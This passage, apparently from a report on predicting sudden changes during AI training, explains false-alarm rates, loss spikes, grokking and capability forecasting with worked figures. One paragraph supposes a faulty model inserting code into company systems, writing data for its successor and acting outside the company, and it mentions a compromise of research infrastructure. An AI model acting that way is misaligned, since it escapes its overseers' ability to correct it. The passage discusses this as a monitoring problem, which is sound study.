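For the water fleas and the ice core, variance was barely better than chance at detecting the artificial transitions, even though they were exactly the kind it is supposed to detect. Yet in the real ice-core record, variance had risen with a Kendall's τ of 0.93, which looks like a very strong warning. Comparing how well the two models fit each record worked much better for the ice core, with no errors, but the test favored this method because the artificial records came from the same two models.

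Even a much better indicator can give mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of systems heading for a transition, is low. Suppose that 5% of systems are heading for one, and that an alarm sounds for 80% of them and for 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, the alarm sounds for 40 of the 50 that are heading for a transition and 190 of the 950 that are safe, so the chance that an alarm is correct is 40/230, or 17%. It stays silent for 10 systems that are in danger and 760 that are safe, so the chance of a transition after silence is 10/770, or 1.3%.

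An alarm with a 17% chance of being followed by a transition may still be worth acting on. If interventions always work, responding to every alarm takes 230 interventions to prevent 40 transitions, which is worthwhile if a transition does more than about six times as much harm as an intervention. But it would be a mistake to repeat the test and treat each alarm as a new discovery, because a safe training loop with an independent 20% chance of a false alarm in every round has an 89% chance of at least one in ten rounds.

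A high detection rate can mean little when false alarms are common, as EWSNet's figures show. If it detects 92% of transitions but also gives false alarms for 80% of safe systems, an alarm raises the estimated chance of a transition from 5% to only 5.7%.

### What silence is worth

The 1.3% figure assumes that the alarm detects every kind of transition equally well. But transitions caused by outside shocks, chance or rapid change may give none of the usual signals. Before such a transition, the alarm may sound no more often than it does for a safe system, which in this example is 20% of the time. If so, silence is equally common in both groups, and the chance of a transition after a silent alarm is still 5%.

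In practice, nobody knows which kind of transition is coming, so the last column of this table shows the results if half of all transitions give no signal. The other columns use the same alarm as before, with different base rates.

| Chance of a transition beforehand | After an alarm | After silence | After silence, if half of transitions give no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
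| 5% | 17% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 38% |

With a base rate of 5%, the alarm now misses 25 transitions in every 1,000 systems, and 20 of those give no signal. Improving the detector doesn't help much, because even if it caught every transition that does give a signal, with no more false alarms, a system with no alarm would still have a 2.6% chance of a transition. Getting that chance much lower requires evidence about which kinds of transition the system can undergo, and the alarm's record doesn't provide it.

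## Loss spikes in large training runs

A single training run is itself a long chain of small updates, or steps, each of which starts from the weights left by the previous one. The training loss usually falls smoothly for weeks, but it sometimes jumps. Most of these loss spikes pass within a few steps, but after some the loss never recovers. A large run can produce hundreds of spikes, its log covers every step, and engineers can rerun the steps that led to a spike. Ecologists had only short records of transitions that nobody could repeat, so loss spikes are a more favorable case for testing whether early data give useful warning.

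The loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training its language model PaLM, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same data caused no spike when the PaLM team replayed them from a different checkpoint. In that paper's own experiments, skipping such data only postponed the next spike. So the data can trigger a spike only when the run is already in a susceptible state.

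### Overshooting in a curved valley

Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves each weight downhill by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. Take a network with a single weight x and a valley-shaped loss, L = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so with a step size of η the update is

x_(n+1) = x_n − ηλx_n = (1 − ηλ)x_n

The weight approaches the bottom of the valley if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the distance from the bottom shrinks by 10% per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 50 steps. At a curvature of 21, the distance grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50. The size of 1 − ηλ is therefore the loop gain of a single training step. *Large Language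 Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley.

In a real network, the curvature of the loss differs by direction and changes during training. Gradient descent tends to raise the largest curvature until it stays near 2/η, and the loss can keep falling for a long time after that. In a small language model, Farid found several directions with curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η, although the curvature along the path that training took was right at 2/η. An alarm triggered when the largest curvature exceeds 2/η would therefore often go off when nothing was wrong.

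### How Adam lets its steps grow

Most large runs use a method called Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average v of the squared slope g² and divides each step by the square root of v:

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Adam's effective step size is η/√v, where η is the learning rate and v is a running average of squared slopes, so Adam takes larger steps where slopes have recently been small. The parameter β₂ sets how quickly older slopes lose weight in this average. A slope's weight halves after about 693 steps with β₂ = 0.999, and after about 14 with β₂ = 0.95.

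Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed that this memory can cause a spike even in the one-weight valley, where the curvature never changes. As the weight nears the bottom, the slopes shrink, v decays and the effective step grows. In their example, with β₂ = 0.99, the step passed the stability limit at step 782 and the slopes began to rise. Adam should then have shortened its steps, but old, small slopes still dominated v, which kept falling. The slopes were not large enough to raise v again until step 845, after which the loss recovered. At the rate v was decaying, the effective step would grow by more than a third in those 63 steps. With a much shorter memory, the same valley produced small oscillations and no spike.

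This mechanism suggests a warning signal, the curvature in the direction of the slope after correcting for Adam's step sizes. In a small network that Bai and colleagues trained with Adam, the largest curvature crossed the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time after the curvature along the slope had also crossed it. In a language model with about 10 million weights, a smoothed version of the signal matched all seven spikes. However, each smoothed value uses data from the next step, so it partly confirms a spike that has already begun. The calculation also takes a lot of compute for models much above 200 million weights, and the largest models have over a thousand times as many.

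Curvature can also mislead because it describes the loss only immediately around the current weights. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, studied six small networks and found that, just before a spike, the loss valley had a flat floor and steep walls. The floor narrows during training until it is about as wide as an ordinary step, which can then run into a wall.

Engineers cause some spikes when they increase the amount of data per step partway through a run, because they usually raise the step size too. *COPUS* explains that Adam's average still reflects the old slopes for a few steps after the change, which pushes the effective step past the limit. Anyone who knows the schedule and this mechanism can predict when such a spike is likely, even if the run has been calm until then.

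### Failures that build up over most of a run

Chen and colleagues studied a slower kind of failure, which they call a time-bomb spike. They trained two models of 404 million weights that differed only in step size. The losses were nearly the same for most of the run. Then one model stopped improving, and its loss rose and never came back down.

The cause was rounding. A language model's last layer scores every possible next word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adam tends to make the average score drift, which would be harmless if computers did exact arithmetic. But most large runs use 16-bit numbers, and the gaps between the numbers this format can represent widen as the numbers get larger. In the usual 16-bit format, scores of 3 and 3.5 stay distinct, while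 1,003 and 1,003.5 both round to 1,004. Two words with those larger scores then get the same probability, when one should be 1.65 times as likely as the other.

In models of 28 million weights, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Runs that also stored the last layer in 16 bits failed earliest, while runs that computed it in 32 bits stayed stable in all five repetitions. The scores drifted in the 32-bit runs too, so an alarm based on their size would have gone off in stable runs. The rounding error is a better warning sign, and engineers can measure it by computing the same scores at both precisions. However, engineers watching only the loss curve would not think to check it, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often it gives false alarms. They also used unusually large step sizes to provoke failures in small models, so the results may not carry over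 fully to ordinary large runs.

### The record of K2-V2 and its successors

The K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes its training logs, which large companies rarely do. *K2-Horizon*, its November 2026 report on six new language models, has an unusually complete account of loss spikes.

The team needed a definition that works at any loss level, because the loss falls and its fluctuations change during a run. For the loss y_t at step t, it computes

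z_t = (y_t − m_t)/(1.4826 · MAD_t)

where m_t is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. MAD_t is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians make the score robust, since a few extreme values barely move them and one spike therefore doesn't hide the next. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one short spike, the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, which gave a z of about 15.

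When a run goes wrong, the engineers resume it from an earlier checkpoint and discard the later steps. They save a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and the report counts only longer rewinds as rollbacks. The engineers trained the flagship model, which has 375 billion weights, in two phases on different mixtures of data.

| Run (billions of weights) | Step size | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of all spikes in the first 40% | Rollbacks |
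|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | decaying | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 | constant | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 | constant | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 | constant | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 | constant | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375, phase 1 | constant | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375, phase 2 | constant | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

A year earlier, the team had trained a model with 70 billion weights. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of that model's loss spikes came in the first 40% of training, and advises developers to "expect and tune for early-phase instability". That pattern would not have correctly predicted the timing of spikes in the new models. In the six runs with a constant step size, only 43% to 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly.

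The team thinks the likely reason is that K2-V2's step size shrank during training. This should help because, in the simple valley, cutting η to a tenth raises the curvature limit of 2/η tenfold. The one new model with a decaying step size had 91% of its spikes early, which fits this explanation, but it was also the smallest model and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size. If the explanation is right, K2-V2's developers were steadily reducing what drives the instability, so its calm later stretch was no evidence about runs that keep the step size constant.

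The count includes every replay of the same steps, which could exaggerate the share of spikes that came late. But the final runs contain no replays, and there too only about half of the 977 spikes came in the first 40% of training.

### A stretch that kept failing

The flagship's worst trouble came about 95% of the way through its first phase. Around step 199,555, the loss rose from its usual 0.9 or so to roughly 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500. The loss spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of it. The engineers then resumed from step 196,000, and the new attempt passed the same point without a spike.

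Soon afterward, near step 200,520, the loss began spiking again. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The loss was normal at step 199,500, but the state saved there evidently already contained whatever made the next spike likely. The normal loss therefore didn't show that the checkpoint was good, and only replaying the run from it revealed the problem. The automatic monitor could not solve this because it can resume from the same checkpoint indefinitely. The team deliberately kept this behavior so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who then decides how far back to go.

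Thirty-five of the flagship's 40 rollbacks followed a spike. In its first phase, 184 of the 267 spikes happened on branches that the team later discarded. Someone who saw only the log of the final run would count 83 spikes and think the process much more stable than it was. This is the same selection problem as judging training loops only by those that survived, except that here the developers kept and published the failures.

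### What the gradient norm and the loss curve missed

The gradient norm measures the overall size of the slopes at each step, and training software usually records it. To test whether it predicts spikes, the K2 team modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Only elevations in the last ten steps were clearly predictive, and those 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. For each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the norm was elevated in the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2.

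These odds are of limited use because spikes are rare. In the final run of phase 1, a spike began about once in 2,500 steps. When the norm is three standard deviations above its usual level, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9³, or about 7, but the chance of a spike at the next step is still only about 1 in 370. The lead time is also at most ten steps, and the team suspects that the rise in the norm may be part of the spike itself. The signal may be weak because it combines all layers. Bai and colleagues found that slopes in some layers shrink before a spike, which a search for rising totals would miss.

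The loss curve was no better at predicting stability. The team trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and their loss curves were almost identical after rescaling. Yet the model with 7 billion weights needed 43 rollbacks, and the one with 3.7 billion needed one. Even models that received the same data in the same order had very different numbers of spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) similarly finds that ordinary ups and downs of the loss repeat when the data order is the same, while the timing of spikes also depends on the random starting weights. A pilot run can therefore predict the general course of the loss without predicting when the main run will spike.

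A model's abilities can also change while its loss stays smooth. When the 3.7-billion-weight model was 20,000 steps into its next stage of training, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by about 15. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. *K2-Horizon* doesn't explain the drop. It may have been partly measurement error, since *K2-V2* attributes unstable GSM8K scores in the earlier model partly to changes in answer format that caused grading errors. Either way, the loss alone would not have revealed the drop, and a test at a slightly different time might have missed it too.

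### Predicting the outcome from the first few epochs

In one setting, predicting whether a run would end well proved much easier than predicting when it would spike. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers, using three types of network and two sets of images. Each run lasted 15 epochs, or passes through the data, unless it broke down earlier. They varied the step size and three other settings, and deliberately chose many combinations near the boundary between success and failure. A run failed if its loss became numerically meaningless or its final accuracy was below a threshold fixed in advance.

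They then trained a prediction model on the settings and the measurements from the first five epochs: loss, accuracy, the consistency of the slopes, the growth of the weights and the share of inactive units. On runs they had set aside, the model explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. It predicted failures with an AUC above 0.99 in all six combinations of network and images. Measurements from the first epoch alone were enough for good predictions. The measurements of slopes and weights improved on the loss and accuracy curves in every case, though sometimes by very little.

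In one of the six combinations, the predictor missed 19 of 289 failures and raised about 12 false alarms among 493 successful runs. Most of the missed failures looked moderately good for five epochs and then either leveled off just below the threshold or collapsed. Early data were thus least useful for runs that started well enough and failed later, which is the case that matters for a training loop that has behaved well so far.

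The predictor also had advantages that a developer of a training loop lacks. It learned from thousands of finished runs, the settings stayed fixed during each run, and five epochs made up a third of each run. Some of the test runs probably had settings very close to those in the training data. When Naik and colleagues applied a predictor to a type of network it hadn't been trained on, it usually still worked, but in the worst case the AUC for picking out the better half of runs fell to 0.72, compared with 0.998 for a predictor trained on that type. They tested no language models or long runs, and they advise against stopping runs automatically based on such predictions.

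### Why spikes are forgiving

The K2 team couldn't predict loss spikes in its flagship model, but it could still train a good model because it could detect and undo them. The loss is available at every step, and every 30 minutes the monitor checks for ten consecutive steps with a high loss, at least one of them very high. If it finds them, it restarts the run from a checkpoint before the spike. In one bad case, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from about 2,000 steps before the spike, and the final version shows no trace of it. The flagship's longest rollback was 4,217 steps, which discarded less than 1% of its training.

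Going back to an earlier checkpoint works only if the fault becomes visible while a good checkpoint still exists. The team deletes most old checkpoints, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. In a time-bomb spike, the drift builds up over much of the run, so going back a few thousand steps may leave most of it in place.

In an iterated training loop, a safety fault can be harder to see and to undo than a loss spike. Nobody has a measure of safety as frequent and direct as the loss. Restoring a checkpoint resets only the training run. It doesn't remove the code that a faulty model has added to the company's systems or the data it has written for its successor, and it doesn't undo anything the model has done outside the company. For example, loading older weights could not have repaired OpenAI's research infrastructure after the July compromise.

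## Grokking and abilities that appear suddenly

Engineers can see a loss spike when it happens, but a neural network can also change internally while every number they watch stays flat, and then suddenly become able to do something new. Ten clean rounds of a training loop therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability that appears this way once training passes some threshold.

### Arithmetic on a 97-hour clock

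The best-studied example comes from Power and colleagues, who in 2022 trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. The network trains on some of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible sums, and researchers test it on the rest. It soon gets all its training sums right but does no better than guessing on the others, often for thousands of steps. Then its accuracy on the unseen sums rises to nearly 100% over a short stretch of training. Power and colleagues called this grokking. In one set of runs in *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), networks had memorized their training sums by about step 250 and grokked at about step 8,900.

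In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. The network represents numbers as angles, so adding two numbers means turning around a circle, and a full turn leads back to zero. It combines the angles with identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Once the researchers understood the finished method, they measured how much of it was present in copies of the network saved during training. The method had grown gradually throughout the flat stretch. Test accuracy jumped only when the method was complete and training was removing the memorized answers. One explanation is that the method and the memorized answers compete. Training in these experiments usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so favors the solution that works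 with smaller weights.

For most of the run, the test score was a poor guide to what was happening in the network. Measuring the network's internals would have revealed the coming change, but Nanda and colleagues could make that measurement only because they had a network that had already grokked. Nobody can do the same for an ability that no model has yet, so researchers have looked for indicators that don't require knowing how a model will perform the task.

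Grokking is convenient for testing such indicators because the runs take little compute to repeat and everyone can agree on when the change happened. It is also artificial. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that outside such simple tasks, researchers have mostly produced grokking by starting training with greatly inflated weights. Nobody has shown that the numerical findings apply to training large language models.

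### Two training steps in either order

A network trains on small batches of examples, one step per batch. The commutator defect measures how much it matters whether the network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, or the reverse. On an evenly sloping loss surface, the order makes no difference. On a curved one it usually does, because each step changes the slope that the next batch has. Write θ_AB for the weights after A and then B, θ_BA for the weights after B and then A, and s_A and s_B for the steps that the two batches would produce from the starting point. Then

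D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖s_A‖ · ‖s_B‖)

where the bars mean length. Dividing by both lengths makes D nearly independent of the step size when steps are small.

For example, a network might have a single weight, now at 0, and a step size of 0.1. Both batches have a slope of 1 at this point, but the slope changes by 2 per unit of weight for batch A and by 5 for batch B. Either batch alone would move the weight to −0.1. If A goes first, B's slope at −0.1 is 0.5, so the weight ends at −0.15. If B goes first, A's slope at −0.1 is 0.8, so the weight ends at −0.18. The two results differ by 0.03, so D is 0.03/(0.1 × 0.1), or 3. If the slopes were constant, the weight would end at −0.2 in either order and D would be 0.

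*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests whether D rises before grokking on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. In Dyck, it predicts the nesting depth at each point in a string of parentheses. D triggers an alarm when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of 11 SCAN runs and 15 of 15 Dyck runs, by 200 to 112,000 steps. The SCAN count leaves out one run that grokked without an alarm, so 11 of 12 would be fairer.

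Xu also intervened in training, and the results suggest that this curvature plays a part in grokking. Suppressing the part of each step that lay outside the network's main directions of movement delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks and in modular arithmetic. Changes that increased D had less consistent effects. They roughly halved the time to grokking on Dyck, helped or hurt on SCAN depending on their strength, and had no effect in modular arithmetic.

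### How much a long lead time is worth

With t for the step at which the network grokked, Xu fitted these power laws:

lead time ≈ 0.149 · t^1.18 (SCAN)

lead time ≈ 0.239 · t^1.13 (Dyck)

Exponents above 1 mean that in slower runs the warning covers a larger share of the run. On SCAN, it covered 53% of the fastest run and 97% of the slowest. Xu considers this pattern especially valuable because slow runs take the longest to wait out.

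However, any alarm that sounds at a roughly fixed time produces the same pattern. If an alarm always sounds at step 1,000, whatever the network is doing, and grokking comes at step 2,000, the lead time is 1,000 steps, or half the run. If grokking comes at step 100,000, the lead time is 99,000 steps, or 99% of the run. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 1.17. Xu's SCAN alarms were close to this. They all sounded between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In three Dyck runs that differed only in their random seed, the alarm sounded at step 200 each time, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The alarm is therefore little help in predicting when grokking will come. The formulas don't help either, because they require t, the value a forecaster is trying to predict.

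The alarm also doesn't guarantee that grokking will follow. In a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu tested six arithmetic operations, two of which never grokked under the settings used. D still grew 30- to 50-fold on those two, so Xu describes its rise as necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The SCAN and Dyck paper reports no false positives in six control runs, but it counted controls that grokked, not controls in which the alarm sounded.

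Another of Xu's indicators worked on only one of the two tasks. It measures how much of the weights' movement during training lies along a single direction. In a Dyck run, this share began to fall 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, it kept rising until after the network had grokked, so an engineer who had learned from Dyck to wait for the fall would have had no warning.

Other indicators have tended to be either early or informative, but not both. Yang's indicator compares the state of a simple clustering model attached to the network with the point at which separate clusters can form. The state crossed that point by step 60 in all 15 runs, usually thousands of steps before grokking. But it also crossed in the three runs without weight decay, which never grokked. The amount of weight decay, which engineers choose, predicted the timing of grokking better. Cutting it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed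 grokking from about step 8,900 to about step 147,000.

*Less is More* (2025) reports that the local dimension of a network's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell markedly only in runs that grokked. But it fell at about the time test accuracy began to rise, so it gave little advance warning. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) measured how much a network's accuracy varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. This variation peaked during the transition, although visible patterns in how the network represented numbers began to form somewhat earlier.

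*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures the ratio of the distance between a network's representations of different answers to the spread among its representations of the same answer. In eight runs that grokked at around step 5,000, this ratio gave an average of 950 steps of warning. A warning based on the total size of the weights came 450 steps too late on average in the same runs, but gave 12,600 steps of warning on a harder task. Because all eight runs grokked, they don't show how often the ratio gives a false alarm.

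### When harsh scoring creates the jump

Grokking happens within a single training run, but language models can show a similar jump from one model size to the next. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' (2022) definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. On such tasks, models do no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

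Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring may create these jumps. A test that accepts only fully correct answers gives no credit for getting closer. If researchers instead measure the probability a model gives to the correct words, the same models often improve smoothly.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a task has ten steps, a model passes only if it gets all of them right, and its errors are independent. Each round of a training loop adds five percentage points to p, the model's chance of getting a step right. Its chance of passing is p^10.

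| Round | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of passing | Chance of no passes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 5 | 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 7 | 80% | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 9 | 90% | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | below 0.01% |

A developer who counted only passes would see almost none for several rounds and then a steep rise, even though the underlying skill grew at a constant rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a test checks only whether a continuous score is above a threshold. The result can jump from 0 to 1 while the score barely changes.

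A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter. If the ten steps make up a break-in to a computer network, an attacker who fails at any step gets nothing, so the pass rate is the right measure of danger, and it does rise suddenly. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues offers a way to anticipate this rise by measuring the individual steps.

Smoother measures can fail too. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared seven weak models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Ranking the models by the probability they gave to correct solutions was no better than ranking them at random. On a set of competition math problems, this method worked somewhat better, but worse than scoring a few attempts at each problem.

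### Smooth totals and sudden parts

By 2026, researchers had evidence that scoring explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites sudden changes in continuous measures, the loss on individual examples, and models' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes in what a model learns. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then leveled off. These drops happened at different times for different tokens, many early and progressively fewer later, so the total loss declined smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025),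 in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, similarly argue that breakthroughs are frequent during training but a single loss figure hides them.

Gradual changes in many parts of a model can also combine to change its behavior suddenly, as they did in controlled experiments that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. So the shape of a curve is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

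Another proposal is that abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, whatever the model's size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) attributes this view to Du and colleagues (2024). If it is right, developers can use the loss to compare models of different sizes, but they still have to find the threshold for each ability.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

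If every small model scores zero on a test, there is no trend to extend to larger models. One way around this is to train the small models briefly on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the amount of this extra training, researchers predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing as the small ones.

van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the test easier by giving the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score near zero without any. They therefore fitted a single curve to both model size and help. In its simplest form, this is

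accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the computing used in training, H is the amount of help, and the β's are fitted constants. (The full version has further constants for the lowest and highest possible scores.) Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model working alone.

The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of language models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing. The method predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. An ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The worst ordinary forecast was nearly 100% when the true score was 12%.

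This is good evidence that some abilities that seem unpredictable can be predicted. But the method needs worked solutions to the test problems, so someone must already be able to solve them. The Delphi forecast also used a stronger model that had seen the solution and helped choose each word. Repeated training runs reduced the average error from 10.2 points, with only the original run at each size, to 3.3 points, with several runs at most sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test the method on safety evaluations. The Delphi models also all share one training recipe, which may not be true of the models in a training loop.

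### Predicting when thirty models would gain an ability

Researchers usually find a precursor, an internal change that regularly comes before a visible one, by looking back at runs whose outcome they know. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for such warnings was found this way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scored warnings as forecasts by predicting when an ability would appear, giving a margin of error, and counting false alarms in runs where the ability never appeared.

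The ability was induction, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. After A B C A B, the model should predict C. Models do this with attention heads, components that use information from earlier tokens. A previous-token head records which token came just before each token. An induction head uses these records to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that. The previous-token head normally forms first, which makes it a natural precursor.

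Howe trained 30 small language models on an artificial language, using identical settings but different random seeds. The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares three signals for predicting the order in which they gained it. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means the signal doesn't help predict the order.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead time |
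|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head reaches a set strength | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below the best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, gradual improvement in behavior | −0.03 | none useful |

The loss does as well as the precursor on correlation alone, but it mostly detects a jump that is already under way. In at least one run, the loss signal came 25 steps after the jump. The models' early behavior improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement was unrelated to when the jump came, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict later rounds from earlier ones.

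Howe used half of the models to derive a forecast window 300 steps wide, which was correct for all 15 of the others. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on new models. It was correct for all 10 that had a wider network and less repetition in their training text, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

The rule still worked after those changes partly because they left the pace of learning much the same. When Howe halved either the step size or the amount of data per step, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled, so the fixed window would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump. Howe therefore switched to predicting the jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm sounds, which was correct for all five models in a further test. The new rule is more robust but much less precise. An alarm at step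 5,500 now gives a window from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole range in which the 30 original models gained the ability.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

An alarm that sounds before every jump may also sound when no jump is coming. Howe therefore tested the precursor alarm on 15 training runs in which induction could not form. Ten models trained on text without repetition, so they had nothing to learn induction from. The other five had only one layer, too few for the two heads to work together. The alarm did not sound in any of the 15 runs.

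Fifteen runs without an alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 18%, by the zero-failure bound. A bigger problem is that these runs may have been too easy. In this language, a model can predict the next token from the current one alone, so without repetition a previous-token head wouldn't improve its predictions, and it doesn't develop one.

Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms. In it, the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In ten runs where the models still couldn't learn induction, the precursor formed anyway and set off a false alarm every time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0% in the earlier language. A false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of run it was measured on, and a developer who had tested the alarm only in the earlier language would have had no reason to doubt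 it.

Howe fixed this by raising the alarm only when the previous-token head and the gradual improvement in behavior were both present at the same check. Neither signal was reliable alone in the new language, where the behavioral signal gave a premature alarm in two of the ten runs that gained the ability. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and put the ten successful runs in the correct order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified this combination before running the test.

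Over the whole project, suitably constructed alarms raised no false alarms in 33 manufactured negatives, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.7%. The count also covers only the traps that Howe thought of. Designing this trap required knowing what else a previous-token head is useful for, and for most abilities nobody knows enough to design a similar one.

### When the training recipe changes

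Howe's language-model alarms kept working after modest changes in training. Alarms for grokking did much worse in the other half of the paper, which uses 466 runs on arithmetic and recognizing handwritten digits. In some of these runs, interventions changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

On ordinary runs with digits, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking, with few false alarms. When Howe applied it to runs with interventions, it gave far less warning. The monitor had learned to avoid false alarms by using the total size of the weights, which in ordinary runs indicated whether grokking was possible. The interventions held the weights at sizes at which ordinary networks never grok, but these networks grokked anyway. According to Howe, such a monitor fails exactly when the training recipe changes.

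A simpler signal, based on what the network represented, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in data sets that contained convincing look-alikes. Combining it with a range of weight sizes, chosen from knowledge of the mechanism rather than fitted to past runs, preserved a warning of 12,400 steps. Alarm thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work on digits, or vice versa.

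Another signal seemed even better, giving 34,200 steps of warning. It failed when Howe tested it on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting the researchers' interventions rather than the approach of grokking. In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%. Permanently stuck networks in those runs showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to grok.

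Howe advises retesting an alarm after any change that could affect the timing, which in an iterated training loop could mean every round. For a small model, each test requires training a few dozen copies, some blocked from gaining the ability. A developer of the largest models typically has one training run and no blocked copies to compare it with.

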